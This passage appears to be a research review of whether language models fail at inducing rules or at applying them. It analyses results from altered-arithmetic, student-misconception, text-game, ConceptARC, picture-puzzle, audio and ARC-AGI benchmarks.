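*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025, revised December 2026) changes the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. Some rules swap two digits, reverse each number or rotate its digits. Others change what a symbol means, add a constant, negate the result or keep only the remainder after division. The last two change the number base and replace one particular number with a trigonometric value.

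To solve 123 + 10 with reversed digits, the solver first reverses both numbers, which gives 321 and 01, or 1. These add up to 322, which is reversed to give 223. The ordinary answer is 133.

For each problem, the prompt either contained worked examples but no rule, or stated the rule in a sentence, such as "The place values of digits were reversed."

| Correct answers (%) | 512 examples, no rule | Rule stated, no examples |
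|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.3 | 81.7 |

Qwen2.5 72B, a 2024 model without reasoning training, scored 30 points higher when given the rule than when given examples. GPT-5 did well at both, leading Qwen by 36 points with examples and only 2 with the rule stated. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theoretical argument that reasoning should help application more than induction, because these sums take only a few steps, so a model gains little from making fewer errors per step. The two models also differ in size, age and maker, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

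Oddly, GPT-5 did worse with the rule than without it, perhaps partly because the stated rules were incomplete. In an illustration of the prompts, the digits 1 and 7 are swapped, and one of the examples is 10 × 3 = 210. This is correct if the solver changes 10 to 70, multiplies by 3 and leaves the result alone. But the researchers often added a note to the stated rule saying that digit changes also affect the final result, which would turn 210 into 270. Examples show whether to change the result, but a one-sentence rule may leave this unclear. If the rules were incomplete in this way, scores of 82% to 84% may be close to the best that any model could achieve with these descriptions.

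Scores with a stated rule were high except in base conversion, where only 43.6% of answers were correct. Some of these errors may come from the prompt, which told models to "always answer using decimal numbers only". In base 8, 15 + 4 is 21, which is 17 in decimal, and the prompt doesn't make clear which of the two is wanted. Cheng and colleagues did not use this instruction and also found that GPT-4 often got sums wrong when told the base, so the wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

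Ordinary arithmetic sometimes gives the right answer by accident. In the illustration with 1 and 7, the test question is 11 + 77, which comes to 88 whether or not the solver swaps the digits. O'Brien and colleagues found 400 such coincidences among 2,025 questions. When they removed these questions, Qwen2.5 72B's score with 512 examples fell from 51.3% to 44.1%, and no model scored above 0.4% without examples.

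The other main obstacle was the models' habit of doing ordinary arithmetic. As the number of examples grew, Qwen2.5 72B gave fewer ordinary answers and more correct ones, but it also applied the new rule incorrectly more often. With swapped or reversed digits, it still often gave the ordinary answer after 512 examples. Versions of Qwen2.5 with extra training in mathematics were less flexible in following the new rules, which suggests that practice at ordinary arithmetic strengthens the habit.

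### Whether wrong answers follow the model's own rule

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to find out which step had failed when a model saw examples and got a sum wrong. They had a second language model turn the rule in the first model's written solution into a Python function, then ran the function on the same problem and compared the result with the first model's answer.

Suppose a model is given 123 + 10 = 223 and infers that the rule is to add 90 to the ordinary answer. If it then answers 12 + 3 with 105, the function will also return 105, which shows that the model applied the wrong rule correctly. Another model may correctly infer that the rule reverses digits, compute 21 + 3 = 24, and answer 24 without reversing it. The function will return 42, which shows that the model made a mistake in applying the rule.

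Across models, the function reproduced the model's own answer in 92% to 99% of cases. When GPT-5 was wrong, its answer followed from its own rule 98% to 99% of the time, and several older models also had high rates. The main analysis sorts failures by cause, so it covers only wrong answers and doesn't show how often a model got the right answer from a wrong rule. A model doing ordinary arithmetic would do so on a fifth of the questions.

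These figures imply that GPT-5 has almost no induction–application gap. With 512 examples, it got 12.3% of the questions wrong. If 2% of those wrong answers departed from its own rule, that is about one question in 400. But reasoning training can't explain much of this, because the older models' wrong answers also mostly followed their own rules. Even a model that got half the questions wrong, and departed from its own rule in 8% of those cases, would do so on only 4% of all questions, so there was little gap for training to reduce.

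Task length probably helps explain why GPT-4's gap on MiniSCAN was so much larger, since reversing digits takes only about four operations. The tests also measured different things. GPT-4 had to apply its rule in a separate prompt, while O'Brien and colleagues compared a rule and an answer that the model wrote together.

Two features of this method could make agreement look too high. First, the model that wrote the Python function saw the whole solution, including the final answer, so if the explanation was vague, it could choose a function that produced that answer. Second, OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's full reasoning trace, so the model had only the explanation that GPT-5 wrote afterwards. GPT-5 could have noticed a mismatch between its rule and its answer while reasoning and changed one of them before writing the explanation. The analysis therefore shows that GPT-5's explanations and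 answers agree, but not that it derived the answers from the rules.

### Reproducing a student's mistake

Some faulty methods in school mathematics are as systematic as correct ones. A student who adds fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators will say that 1/4 + 1/3 is 2/7, and will get other sums wrong in the same way. A benchmark released in January 2026 turns 101 such mistakes, taken from studies of mathematics teaching, into computer programs. The programs compute the answer a student with a given misconception would give to any suitable problem.

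Nine models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, attempted three tasks: solving problems correctly, applying a mistake from a description of it, and predicting a student's next answer after seeing one worked example of the mistake. In the prediction task, the new problem was either the same type as the first or a different type, such as a word problem after an equation.

| Accuracy (%) | Solves correctly | Told the mistake | Shown a mistake, same type of problem | Shown a mistake, different type |
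|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.0 | 48.8 | 77.1 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking version | 70.1 | 53.9 | 74.2 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-80B, direct version | 69.8 | 30.6 | 69.9 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.4 | 39.6 | 47.7 | 34.6 |
| Average of all nine models | 65.7 | 32.3 | 56.1 | 40.5 |

On average, models applied a mistake described to them less than half as often as they solved a problem correctly. A model that can add fractions correctly has to use the faulty method instead. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful makes this harder, because it encourages them to correct mistakes. Thimmaiah and colleagues found a similar effect when they swapped the meanings of plus and minus.

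The two versions of Qwen3-80B are the most useful comparison for judging the effect of reasoning. They solved problems equally well, but the thinking version was 23 points better at applying a described mistake and only 4 to 5 points better when it had to work out the mistake from an example. As a result, the difference between showing the model a mistake in a different type of problem and telling it the mistake shrank from 21 points to 3. Theory predicts this larger gain in application than in induction. However, the two versions were trained separately, so the effect may not come from the reasoning alone.

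For most of the models, one example was more useful than a description, even when the new problem was of a different type. The two tests didn't use exactly the same set of mistakes, because only 77 of the 101 came with more than one type of problem. But a description often leaves out something the model needs. According to one description, students give algebraic letters fixed values, "often based on the letter's position in the alphabet", and the examples are x = 10 and a = 1. Since x is the 24th letter, a model could not have worked out from the description that x = 10.

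The programs also sometimes do more than the named mistake requires. In one problem, a student solving 5x + 29 = 114 moves the 29 to the other side without changing its sign, which gives 5x = 143. A model that made only this mistake would answer 28.6, but the student's answer is 28.

Similar problems may have lowered the scores for correct solving. The four large models in the table all scored between 65% and 70% on school mathematics, although their performance differs greatly on harder tests. gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning-trained model from OpenAI, predicted a student's wrong answer to a similar problem more often than it solved a problem correctly. The most plausible explanation is that an example shows what form the answer should take. Some of the "errors" in the first two columns are therefore probably answers in the wrong form.

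Showing the student's working as well as the answer raised average accuracy on different types of problem from 40.5% to 46.5%. Llama-3.3-70B, which has no thinking mode, gained 14 points, while the thinking version of Qwen3-80B gained 3. The thinking version may already have been able to reconstruct most of the missing steps.

### Acting on a rule in a game

Applying a rule often takes more than knowing what it requires. In June 2026, another group released a text adventure game in which a model reads records of past episodes, works out a hidden rule and then has to act on it over several turns.

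Each character in the game has a class, such as ranger or merchant, and a role, such as prophet or berserker. In one task, the class and the role each add a fixed amount to the size of the weapon needed to defeat the character. Suppose the records show the following:

- A ranger-prophet needs a weapon of size 4.
- A merchant-prophet needs size 3.
- A merchant-berserker needs size 2.

Changing a merchant to a ranger adds 1 to the required weapon size, so a ranger-berserker needs size 3. The model then has to go to the shop, buy a weapon of that size, travel to the character and fight.

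In four of the eight tasks, the rule determines which item to buy. In the other four, which the researchers call procedural, it determines an extra step, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon. In each group, one task uses the additive kind of rule described above. In another, class and role control separate properties, such as size and colour. In a third, the class determines which property the role controls, and in the last, one role overrides the usual rule. The prompt also mixes in four episodes that follow no pattern.

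The researchers scored induction and application separately. For induction, the model described the rule in words, and a second language model graded the description from 0 to 2. The researchers then rescaled these grades to run from 0 to 1. On a sample of 99 descriptions, the grading model agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

The second score combines success with efficiency:

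score = success rate × (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of tries needed to go through every option, and t is the try on which the model succeeded. With five possible weapon sizes, a model scores 1 for succeeding on the first try, 0.38 on the second, 0.17 on the third and 0 on the fifth, so one wrong purchase loses more than half the marks. (The paper's worked example gives 0.42 for the third try, an arithmetic error.)

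The table averages the published scores over the four tasks in each group.

| | Acting: items | Acting: extra steps | Stating: items | Stating: extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

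Across all eight tasks, people scored 13 points higher than the best model, gpt-oss-120b, on acting and 30 points higher on stating the rule. Their lead on acting came entirely from the tasks with extra steps. On items, the two best models did slightly better than people.

The human scores are only a rough guide, because they come from seven participants who each played one version of every task, while the models played 20. They probably also understate how well people applied their rules, because some participants mistyped names or went to the wrong place, and these slips counted against their efficiency.

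People generally acted on the rule efficiently if they could state it and did badly if they couldn't. The correlation between scores for stating the rule and acting on it was 0.85 for people but only 0.54 for models. For models, it was 0.72 on items and 0.36 on extra steps, though the 0.36 could be due to chance. Gemini-3.1-Flash, for example, scored 0.60 at acting on the override rule for items but zero at stating it.

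To see what acting adds, the researchers also asked two models a direct question about each character, such as which item the player must buy. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on these questions was 0.096 above its acting score for items and 0.268 above it for extra steps. A model that acted on its own answers would score at least as high in the game as on the questions, because a correct first try earns full credit and later tries can still earn partial credit. The lower acting scores therefore show that GPT-5.4-mini did not always act on its correct answers.

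That loss need not come from misapplying a known rule. The direct question states that some characters require an extra step and lists the possible kinds, while the game prompt states only that the rules shown may be incomplete. GPT-5.4-mini may have worked out the missing step when asked about it but not looked for one while playing. By contrast, Qwen3.5-27B's acting score on extra steps was 0.111 higher than its accuracy on the questions, perhaps because it could try again after a failure.

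The experiment also gave models little chance to reason, because the researchers limited each reply to 512 tokens and required models to give the action before the reason for it. The poor results on extra steps are therefore weak evidence of what the same models could do with a long reasoning trace.

Prompts that told the models to propose several rules and check them helped with items. Qiu and colleagues' method raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 0.42 to 0.87 on the task where class and role control separate properties. No prompting method reliably helped with extra steps.

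### Whether the examples fix the rule

Any set of examples fits more than one rule, as *A2RBench* (2026) points out, but in practice this matters much more in some tests than in others.

In the altered arithmetic, ambiguity matters only when there are few examples. The example 123 + 10 = 223 fits both reversing digits and adding 90, and both kinds of rule are among the nine. O'Brien and colleagues found that ambiguity could account for up to 59 points of GPT-5's accuracy with one example, but almost none with 16 or more. Ambiguity therefore doesn't explain why Qwen2.5 72B did so much worse than GPT-5 with 512 examples.

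At the other extreme, the benchmark of students' mistakes gives the model only one worked problem. In one example, a student wrongly splits |x − 2| into |x| − |2|. When x is 10, this gives 8, which is also the correct answer. A model given only the student's answer cannot detect the mistake, let alone identify it.

The adventure game's designers worked out the smallest set of episodes needed to determine each rule. For the additive rule, the episodes must be linked by shared classes or roles. If the records showed only that a ranger-prophet needs size 4 and a merchant-berserker needs size 2, nobody could work out what a ranger-berserker needs, because each total could be split between class and role in several ways.

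They then gave two models fewer episodes than this minimum, exactly the minimum, or twice as many. On about half of the tasks, scores rose until there were enough episodes to determine the rule, and doubling that number didn't raise them further. Scores on these tasks therefore depended on whether the episodes determined the rule rather than on how many there were, which is good evidence that the models were inducing rules.

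On the task where class decides which property of the item the role controls, scores peaked before there were enough episodes to determine the rule, then fell. The researchers attribute this to copying. If the records show three different items and one is correct, a model that copies an item at random will succeed a third of the time. More episodes add more items, which lowers that chance. The models' scores rose and fell with that chance rather than with the amount of information about the rule.

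People rarely seem to fail because the examples fit more than one rule. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) presents programs that reproduce people's attempts at puzzles, including the wrong ones. Only 1.7% of the modelled attempts used a rule that fit every example but gave a different answer on the test. The results suggest that people often settle for a rule that explains only some of the examples.

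Models can also fail to state a rule that the examples determine completely. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) described objects by seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. The hidden rule used only a few of these attributes, and might require one to be high and another to be low. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled objects, and the researchers checked that all permitted rules fitting these examples would give the same label to any other object.

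Four ordinary models labelled new objects correctly 67% to 83% of the time when they answered directly. The rules they stated gave the right label only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For about a third of the objects that a model had labelled correctly, its stated rule gave the opposite label. The models never named exactly the right attributes, and typically listed nearly every attribute they had seen.

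Ambiguity can't be the cause, since the examples allowed only one rule. General difficulty in applying rules can't be the cause either, because the models predicted much better when Liu and colleagues gave them the correct rule. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with lists of numbers, and it is the reverse of an induction–application gap. None of the four models was reasoning-trained, and chain-of-thought prompting did not reliably improve the rules they stated.

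*SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) uses invented languages to test whether models notice when the examples don't settle a question. The prompt defines 128 possible languages and gives three dictionary facts that rule out all but 16. In one case, all 16 translate "helu" as "fox", so a model asked for the translation should answer. But eight of the 16 put the subject first and eight put the verb first, so a model asked about word order should decline to answer. The prompt gives the procedure for deciding whether to answer, so the model only has to follow it.

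When they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, models with up to 32 billion parameters could not distinguish questions that the facts settled from questions that the facts left open. Those that followed the required format answered almost equally often in both cases. A model with 235 billion parameters did no better when it had to answer directly, but it scored 67.1% when it could write a reasoning trace. Declining every question would score 50%. A trace did not help a reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters.

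Xu and Guan emphasise that even the large model left 94% of their question groups unsolved, but a group counts as solved only if all eight answers are right. A model that got each answer right 67.1% of the time, with independent errors, would solve about 8 of the 192 groups, and the large model solved 11. The reasoning trace clearly helped, although the model was still far from reliable at recognising when several rules remained possible.

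### Training models to find rules

Practice might help models that are worse at finding rules than at applying them. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 2,500 sets of eight examples for each of their nine rules. Accuracy on the training problems rose by up to 61 points, but most of the improvement did not carry over to new problems. On new sums with swapped digits, accuracy fell by 21 points. The clear exception was the rule of negating the result, where accuracy on new problems rose by 55 points.

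They also trained the model on eight of the rules and tested it on the ninth. Accuracy rose by 31 points when the ninth rule was negation but fell by 26 points when it was swapping digits. Training on a single rule made the model worse at all the others. They conclude that the model memorised surface patterns rather than learning a general skill of induction.

That conclusion may be too strong. The trained model started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, but it was compared with the Instruct version, which had received further training in following instructions. That difference could explain some of the losses. Eight examples may also be too few to determine some of the rules, since ambiguity became negligible only from about 16.

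Liu and colleagues got a much better result by training a model to state rules as well as use them. They trained the Instruct version of the same small model on rules of the form "at least m of these conditions hold". The table shows its results on new rules of this form.

| Training | Labels correct, answering directly | Rules stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Stating rules only | 50% | 96% |
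| Stating rules and predicting labels | 98% | 97% |

The model in the second row is an unusually clear case of one that can state a rule without using it. It stated nearly every rule correctly but did no better than chance when asked for a label directly. Training it to state rules did not improve its direct answers until the training rewarded those as well. It might have done better if it had written down the rule before answering.

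The training also worked on two forms of rule that the model had not practised, which require either every condition to hold or at least one. With joint training, the model stated at least 94% of these rules correctly. But both forms are special cases of what it had learned, since "all three conditions" means "at least three of three" and "any condition" means "at least one". This is a much smaller step than going from negating a result to swapping digits, so the two studies don't really conflict. Training can teach a model to find rules of a familiar family, but neither study shows that it can teach induction in general.

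### Why the results differ

Habit explains much of the difference between the results on the arithmetic and on the students' mistakes. Both tests require the model to ignore what it knows about mathematics. But in the arithmetic test, the model is told that the notation has changed, and hundreds of examples confirm it. In the other test, it has to imitate an error that it learned to correct in training. Habit can't explain the poor results in the adventure game, where the rules are arbitrary. GPT-5.4-mini's scores hardly changed when the researchers replaced meaningful names with invented words.

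Task length matters more in the game. A sum with reversed digits takes about four operations in a single reply, while defeating a character takes at least four actions over several turns, plus any extra steps. But ordinary slips are unlikely to explain GPT-5.4-mini's drop of 0.268. A drop that large over five actions would require independent slips on at least 6% of actions, which is a very high rate for actions as simple as going to a shop. It seems more likely that the model often overlooked the extra step, or did not connect the rule with what it was doing.

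The tests also differ in how fully they specify the rule, both when they state it and when they give examples. With 512 sums, the examples can specify an arithmetic rule more completely than the sentence describing it, which would favour induction. One worked mistake can be consistent with several faulty methods, but so can a vague description of the mistake. In the game, the episodes provide barely more evidence than the model needs to infer the rule, and it has to ignore the episodes that follow no pattern. Low scores therefore don't always mean that the model failed to apply a stated rule or to induce one from examples.

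## Experiments with grids, pictures and sound

A model can find the right rule and apply it correctly but still give a wrong answer because it misread the puzzle. In Qiu and colleagues' notation, y′ = I(h)(x), the rule h and the interpreter I may both be sound while the model works from a mistaken version of x. This error is much more likely with pictures and recordings than with text puzzles, where the model receives every number exactly. An experimenter who sees a right rule and a wrong answer in a picture or sound task may therefore blame rule application when the model misperceived the input.

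### The same puzzles as text and as images

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

The grid experiments tested the reasoning-trained models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each answer contained both a rule in English and an output grid. The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from runs with medium reasoning effort in which the models could write and run Python.

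The researchers sorted the rules by hand into intended, unintended and incorrect. An intended rule uses the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit all of them. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. A person and Claude both gave this rule, in slightly different words. Gemini, working from text, proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the colour's digit, and removing the first two. This fits every example, but the digits are arbitrary labels, and the rule gave the wrong grid on the test. o3 proposed removing every shape of the smallest size, which doesn't fit all the examples.

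When given the puzzles as text, o3 produced the correct grid on 75.6% of them, slightly more than the 73% that people managed from images. GPT-4o, which is not reasoning-trained, scored 8.3% with Python and 14.6% without it. Beger and colleagues did not grade GPT-4o's rules, so the results don't show how much of the gap between the models comes from induction and how much from application.

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is a little too low because 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding them raises it to 9%. People also saw colours instead of digits, so they could not have sorted shapes by digit as Gemini did. Nobody has tested whether people would take such shortcuts if shown the text version.

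o3's errors are also informative. The paper's percentages imply that o3 got 117 of the text puzzles wrong. It gave an unintended rule on 61 of these, an incorrect rule on 42 and the intended rule on only 11. So over half of its wrong grids came with a rule that fit every example. This is a problem of identifiability, and it looks like an application failure only to someone who marks the grid and assumes that a rule fitting the examples must be the right one.

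More reasoning did not solve this problem. When o3 worked from text without Python, raising its reasoning effort from low to medium increased its correct grids from 68.3% to 77.1%. But the number of intended rules rose only from 257 to 262, while unintended rules rose from 99 to 136 and incorrect ones fell from 118 to 81. The extra reasoning apparently helped o3 find rules that fit the examples, but not the ones the designers meant. Sun and Saparov found a similar difference between explaining every observation and finding the simplest explanation. The o3 results come from single runs. When the researchers repeated a subset three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time on only about 55% of puzzles, although the totals were much more stable.

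### A right rule and a misread picture

The table shows how often each model gave the intended rule and how often it then produced the correct grid. The counts were calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Correct grids, of 480 | Intended rules, of 480 | Both | Correct grid given the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 363 | 275 | 264 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 290 | 221 | 210 | 95% |
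| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 264 | 276 | 212 | 77% |
| o3, images | 140 | 192 | 98 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 33 | 69 | 19 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 28 | 113 | 22 | 19% |

With text, o3 and Gemini almost always got the right result by using the intended rule. Claude did worse, partly because of strict marking. Twenty of its grids were correct but in the wrong format, for example with commas between the rows.

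With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. For o3 the figures were 40.0% and 29.2%, and for Gemini 23.5% and 5.8%. This gap between induction and application probably does not reflect a general weakness in applying rules, since such a weakness should also have appeared when the same models were given the same puzzles as text.

Another result in the paper seems to contradict this gap. Beger and colleagues found that over 90% of the models' grids matched the rules the models stated, including 97.4% of o3's grids from images. Yet o3 stated the intended rule but produced a wrong grid on 94 image puzzles, 20% of the total. If only 2.6% of its grids failed to match its stated rules, o3 can have broken its own rule on at most 12 of those 94 puzzles.

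The annotators judged whether the rule described the change visible in the model's grid, not whether the grid was correct. For example, a model might correctly decide to remove the top and bottom objects but read a ten-row grid as having nine rows. If it removes the right two objects from its nine-row copy, its output matches its rule but is still wrong. The annotators recorded such mistakes separately as visual errors, and found them in 49% of o3's answers to image puzzles, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Typical examples were wrong grid dimensions, slightly misplaced objects and colours converted to the wrong digits.

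The matching figures also leave out answers with a missing or malformed grid or an unclear rule, so they don't cover every failure. A match doesn't prove that the model used the rule to make the grid.

The effect of Python on o3 supports the perceptual explanation. Without Python, o3 gave the intended rule on 146 image puzzles but the correct grid on only 15 of those, or 10%. With Python, the share rose to 51%. On text puzzles, the share was 97% without Python and 96% with it. If Python had mainly helped o3 apply rules, it should have helped with text as well as images, unless o3 had no room to improve on text. The models often used Python's image-processing libraries to work out what was in the picture, which would help only with images.

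The size of the output may also affect scores. In clean-up puzzles, the solver has to remove stray cells from a pattern and copy everything else. o3 scored 47% on these with text input, while people scored 89%. On counting puzzles, which usually need only a short row or column as output, o3 scored 80% and people 61%. Beger and colleagues conclude that models struggle to produce complex grids. But on the clean-up puzzles, about half of the models' rules that fit the examples were not the intended ones, so the low score partly reflects failures to infer the intended rule.

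### Three questions about each picture

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *STEMBIND*, blame application more directly. Their benchmark contains 2,298 picture puzzles like those in intelligence tests. For each picture, they ask a model:

- **Perception questions**, 6.5 on average, about what the picture contains
- **A rule question**, which asks the model to select the pattern behind the picture
- **The full question**, which asks which of four options completes the puzzle

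The experiment tested 24 models in direct mode, which still allowed a few hundred words of explanation. All but two did better on the rule question than on the full question. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, scored 65.4% on the rule question and 41.3% on the full question, and GPT-5.4 scored 60.1% and 31.8%.

In the best-known result, models missed the full question about a picture in 51.2% of the cases where they had correctly answered the rule question and every perception question. This figure pools 1,385 such cases from two families of open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, all in direct mode, so it doesn't cover the strongest commercial models or thinking mode.

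Choosing a rule from a list is easier than finding one, and a model can also guess. Qwen3.5-27B scored about 65%, but if the list has four rules, a model could get that score by knowing the answer 54% of the time and guessing otherwise. To exclude lucky guesses, He and colleagues also counted only the cases in which the model both selected the right rule and stated it correctly. In those cases, the models still missed 48% of the full questions. But the model could see the correct rule in the list when it stated it. The full question has no list, so the model has to find the rule again, and some of the 48% may be failures of induction.

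In a further experiment that helps settle this, the researchers gave seven Qwen3.5 models more and more of the solution in words before asking the full question.

| Information supplied, each row adding to the last | Full questions correct, average (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 |
| What the picture contains | 30.0 |
| The rule | 38.1 |
| How the rule relates to the candidate answers | 49.0 |
| What the correct answer looks like | 53.4 |

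Adding the rule raised accuracy by 8 points, and explaining how the rule related to the candidates added another 11. He and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is linking a rule to a particular case. Accuracy was only 38.1% with the rule supplied, so failure to find the rule can't be the main problem.

The last row suggests that perception is a large part of the problem. In that condition, the model has a description of the correct answer and only has to choose the picture that fits, with no rule left to apply, yet it is wrong almost half the time. Some of these errors may come from the added text, since an irrelevant description lowered accuracy to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But many probably come from misreading the four options.

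In one of the paper's examples, the first row of the puzzle combines a solid with 27 small triangular faces and one with 48 to make a solid with 75. The second row starts with solids that have 12 and 15, so the answer must have 27. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all worked out that number, but each chose a different wrong option. The paper classifies these errors as failures to link the rule to an answer rather than failures of perception. However, finding the right option requires counting the small faces in each picture. GPT-5.4 said it chose its option because it had "a dense triangular partition", which suggests that it didn't count them.

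The researchers also compared direct and thinking modes in ten models. Thinking raised accuracy on perception questions in nine of the ten, but lowered it on rule and full questions in all ten. The changes in perception, rule and full accuracy were +2.4, −1.8 and −4.6 points for GPT-5.4, and +1.4, −4.8 and −7.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B. In every model, full-question accuracy fell 2 to 3.5 points more than rule accuracy. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that thinking makes application worse.

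One reason to doubt these figures is the limit of 32,768 tokens on every answer, which could have cut off long reasoning. He and colleagues report that at most 5.4% of any model's answers reached the limit and that the 95th percentile of length was always below it. These statements conflict for Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B. If 5.4% of Qwen3.5-4B's answers reached the limit, the 95th percentile must be 32,768 tokens, but the paper gives 23,456. Even so, cut-off answers are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because only 0.2% of GPT-5.4's answers reportedly reached the limit.

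The changes are also suspiciously regular. The paper divides the puzzles into nine categories, and full-question accuracy fell by between 3 and 11 points in every category for all ten models. Small samples normally vary more. The direct-mode scores of one model, grok-4.2-beta, exactly fit a sample of 345 puzzles, with 21 in the category about changes of style. One answer out of 21 changes the score by 4.8 points, so two runs on the same 21 puzzles can't produce the changes reported for that category, which are −0.3 points for rule questions and −3.5 for full questions. The thinking results must come from a different set of puzzles or from a calculation the paper doesn't describe.

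A separate check of the errors themselves is more useful. The researchers labelled 1,800 answers from each mode by their first serious mistake, without knowing which mode had produced them. Thinking reduced perception errors from 9.0 to 6.8 per 100 answers, but the model more often stated the right rule and then applied it to the wrong part of the puzzle. Those errors rose from 13.8 to 22.4 per 100 answers, and they were twice as common in the longest third of the reasoning traces as in the shortest third. Length may not be the cause, because harder puzzles probably lead to longer traces. The result is weak evidence that thinking harms application, and the experiment is worth repeating with complete scores for both modes.

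### Writing down what the model should hear

Wei, Ma and Chen (2026), in *AuDiR*, separated perception from application by telling the model what it should have heard. They built 201 multiple-choice questions about recordings. In one group, the model hears a car drive past a microphone and has to estimate its speed. The engine sounds higher as the car approaches and lower as it drives away. If the two frequencies are f₁ and f₂ and the speed of sound is c, the car's speed is

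v = c(f₁ − f₂) / (f₁ + f₂)

If a car's sound has a frequency of 220 Hz as it approaches and 200 Hz after it passes, and the speed of sound is 343 metres per second, the car is travelling at about 16 metres per second, or 59 km/h. Hearing the two frequencies is perception, and putting them into the Doppler formula is application. The correct answer comes from the car's cruise control, so it doesn't depend on anyone's analysis of the sound.

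The researchers tested one model, Gemini-3.8-flash, with different amounts of help. All the questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Information supplied with the question | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Recording | 29.3 |
| Recording and rule | 31.3 |
| Recording, rule and written observations, such as the two frequencies | 98.5 |
| Rule only, no recording | 23.9 |

The model got almost everything right once it had the observations in writing. Wei and colleagues classified each question by the first condition in which the model answered correctly. They counted the model as capable if it needed only the recording, as lacking knowledge if it also needed the rule, and as failing at perception if it needed the observations too. They counted a failure of application only if the model was wrong in all three conditions.

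By this method, perception accounts for 122 of the 201 questions (60.7%) and application for none. The model answered three questions (1.5%) incorrectly even when given both the rule and the observations, but it had answered them correctly with less help, so the definition of application excludes them and they were counted in other categories.

The definition could miss far more failures in a weaker model. A model that can't apply the rule and guesses independently in each condition has only a 42% chance (0.75³) of being wrong all three times, so the other 58% of its failures would count as something else. Wei and colleagues describe their categories as labels for patterns of answers and don't claim that each one identifies a cause.

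Guessing also affects the other categories. The model scored 29.3% from the recording alone, barely above chance, so it may have answered many of the 59 questions in the "capable" group correctly by luck. Adding the rule corrected 20 answers but made 16 correct ones wrong, so there is little sign that the model lacked knowledge. The true share of perception failures is probably higher than 60.7%.

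The experiment is an easy test of rule application. Most of the rules take only a step or two, and the researchers designed the numerical questions so that applying the rule to the written observations would give the right option. A near-perfect score is consistent with the earlier results on short, exact procedures, but it doesn't show how well the model would apply a long one.

The answer options may explain why written descriptions helped so much more here than in He and colleagues' experiment. In *AuDiR* the options are words and numbers, so a model with written observations no longer needs the audio. The options in *STEMBIND* are pictures, which the model still has to interpret correctly no matter how much of the solution it is given in words.

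### High scores on ARC-AGI

ConceptARC is a simpler relative of ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that AI companies often use to show how well their models reason. ARC-AGI-2 has harder grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, has games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by playing.

Scores have risen quickly. In late 2025, ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmarks, reported that the best commercial model it had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and that the winner of its annual competition scored 24%. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the next winner scored 91.25%. Results on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on what information the model can carry from one move to the next.

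| ARC-AGI-3 score (%) | Standard set-up, model keeps only its own notes | Maker's set-up, model also keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard set-up, 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. A low score in the standard set-up may therefore mean that the model found a rule and then lost track of it.

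A system that gets 91.25% of puzzles right can have the right rule and the wrong result on at most 8.75% of them, so high scores limit how large an induction–application gap can be. But they don't show that the system found the intended rules, since o3 often produced correct ConceptARC grids without them. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC-AGI puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&", leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1, the original benchmark, and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2, so the model probably relied partly on the familiar digits.

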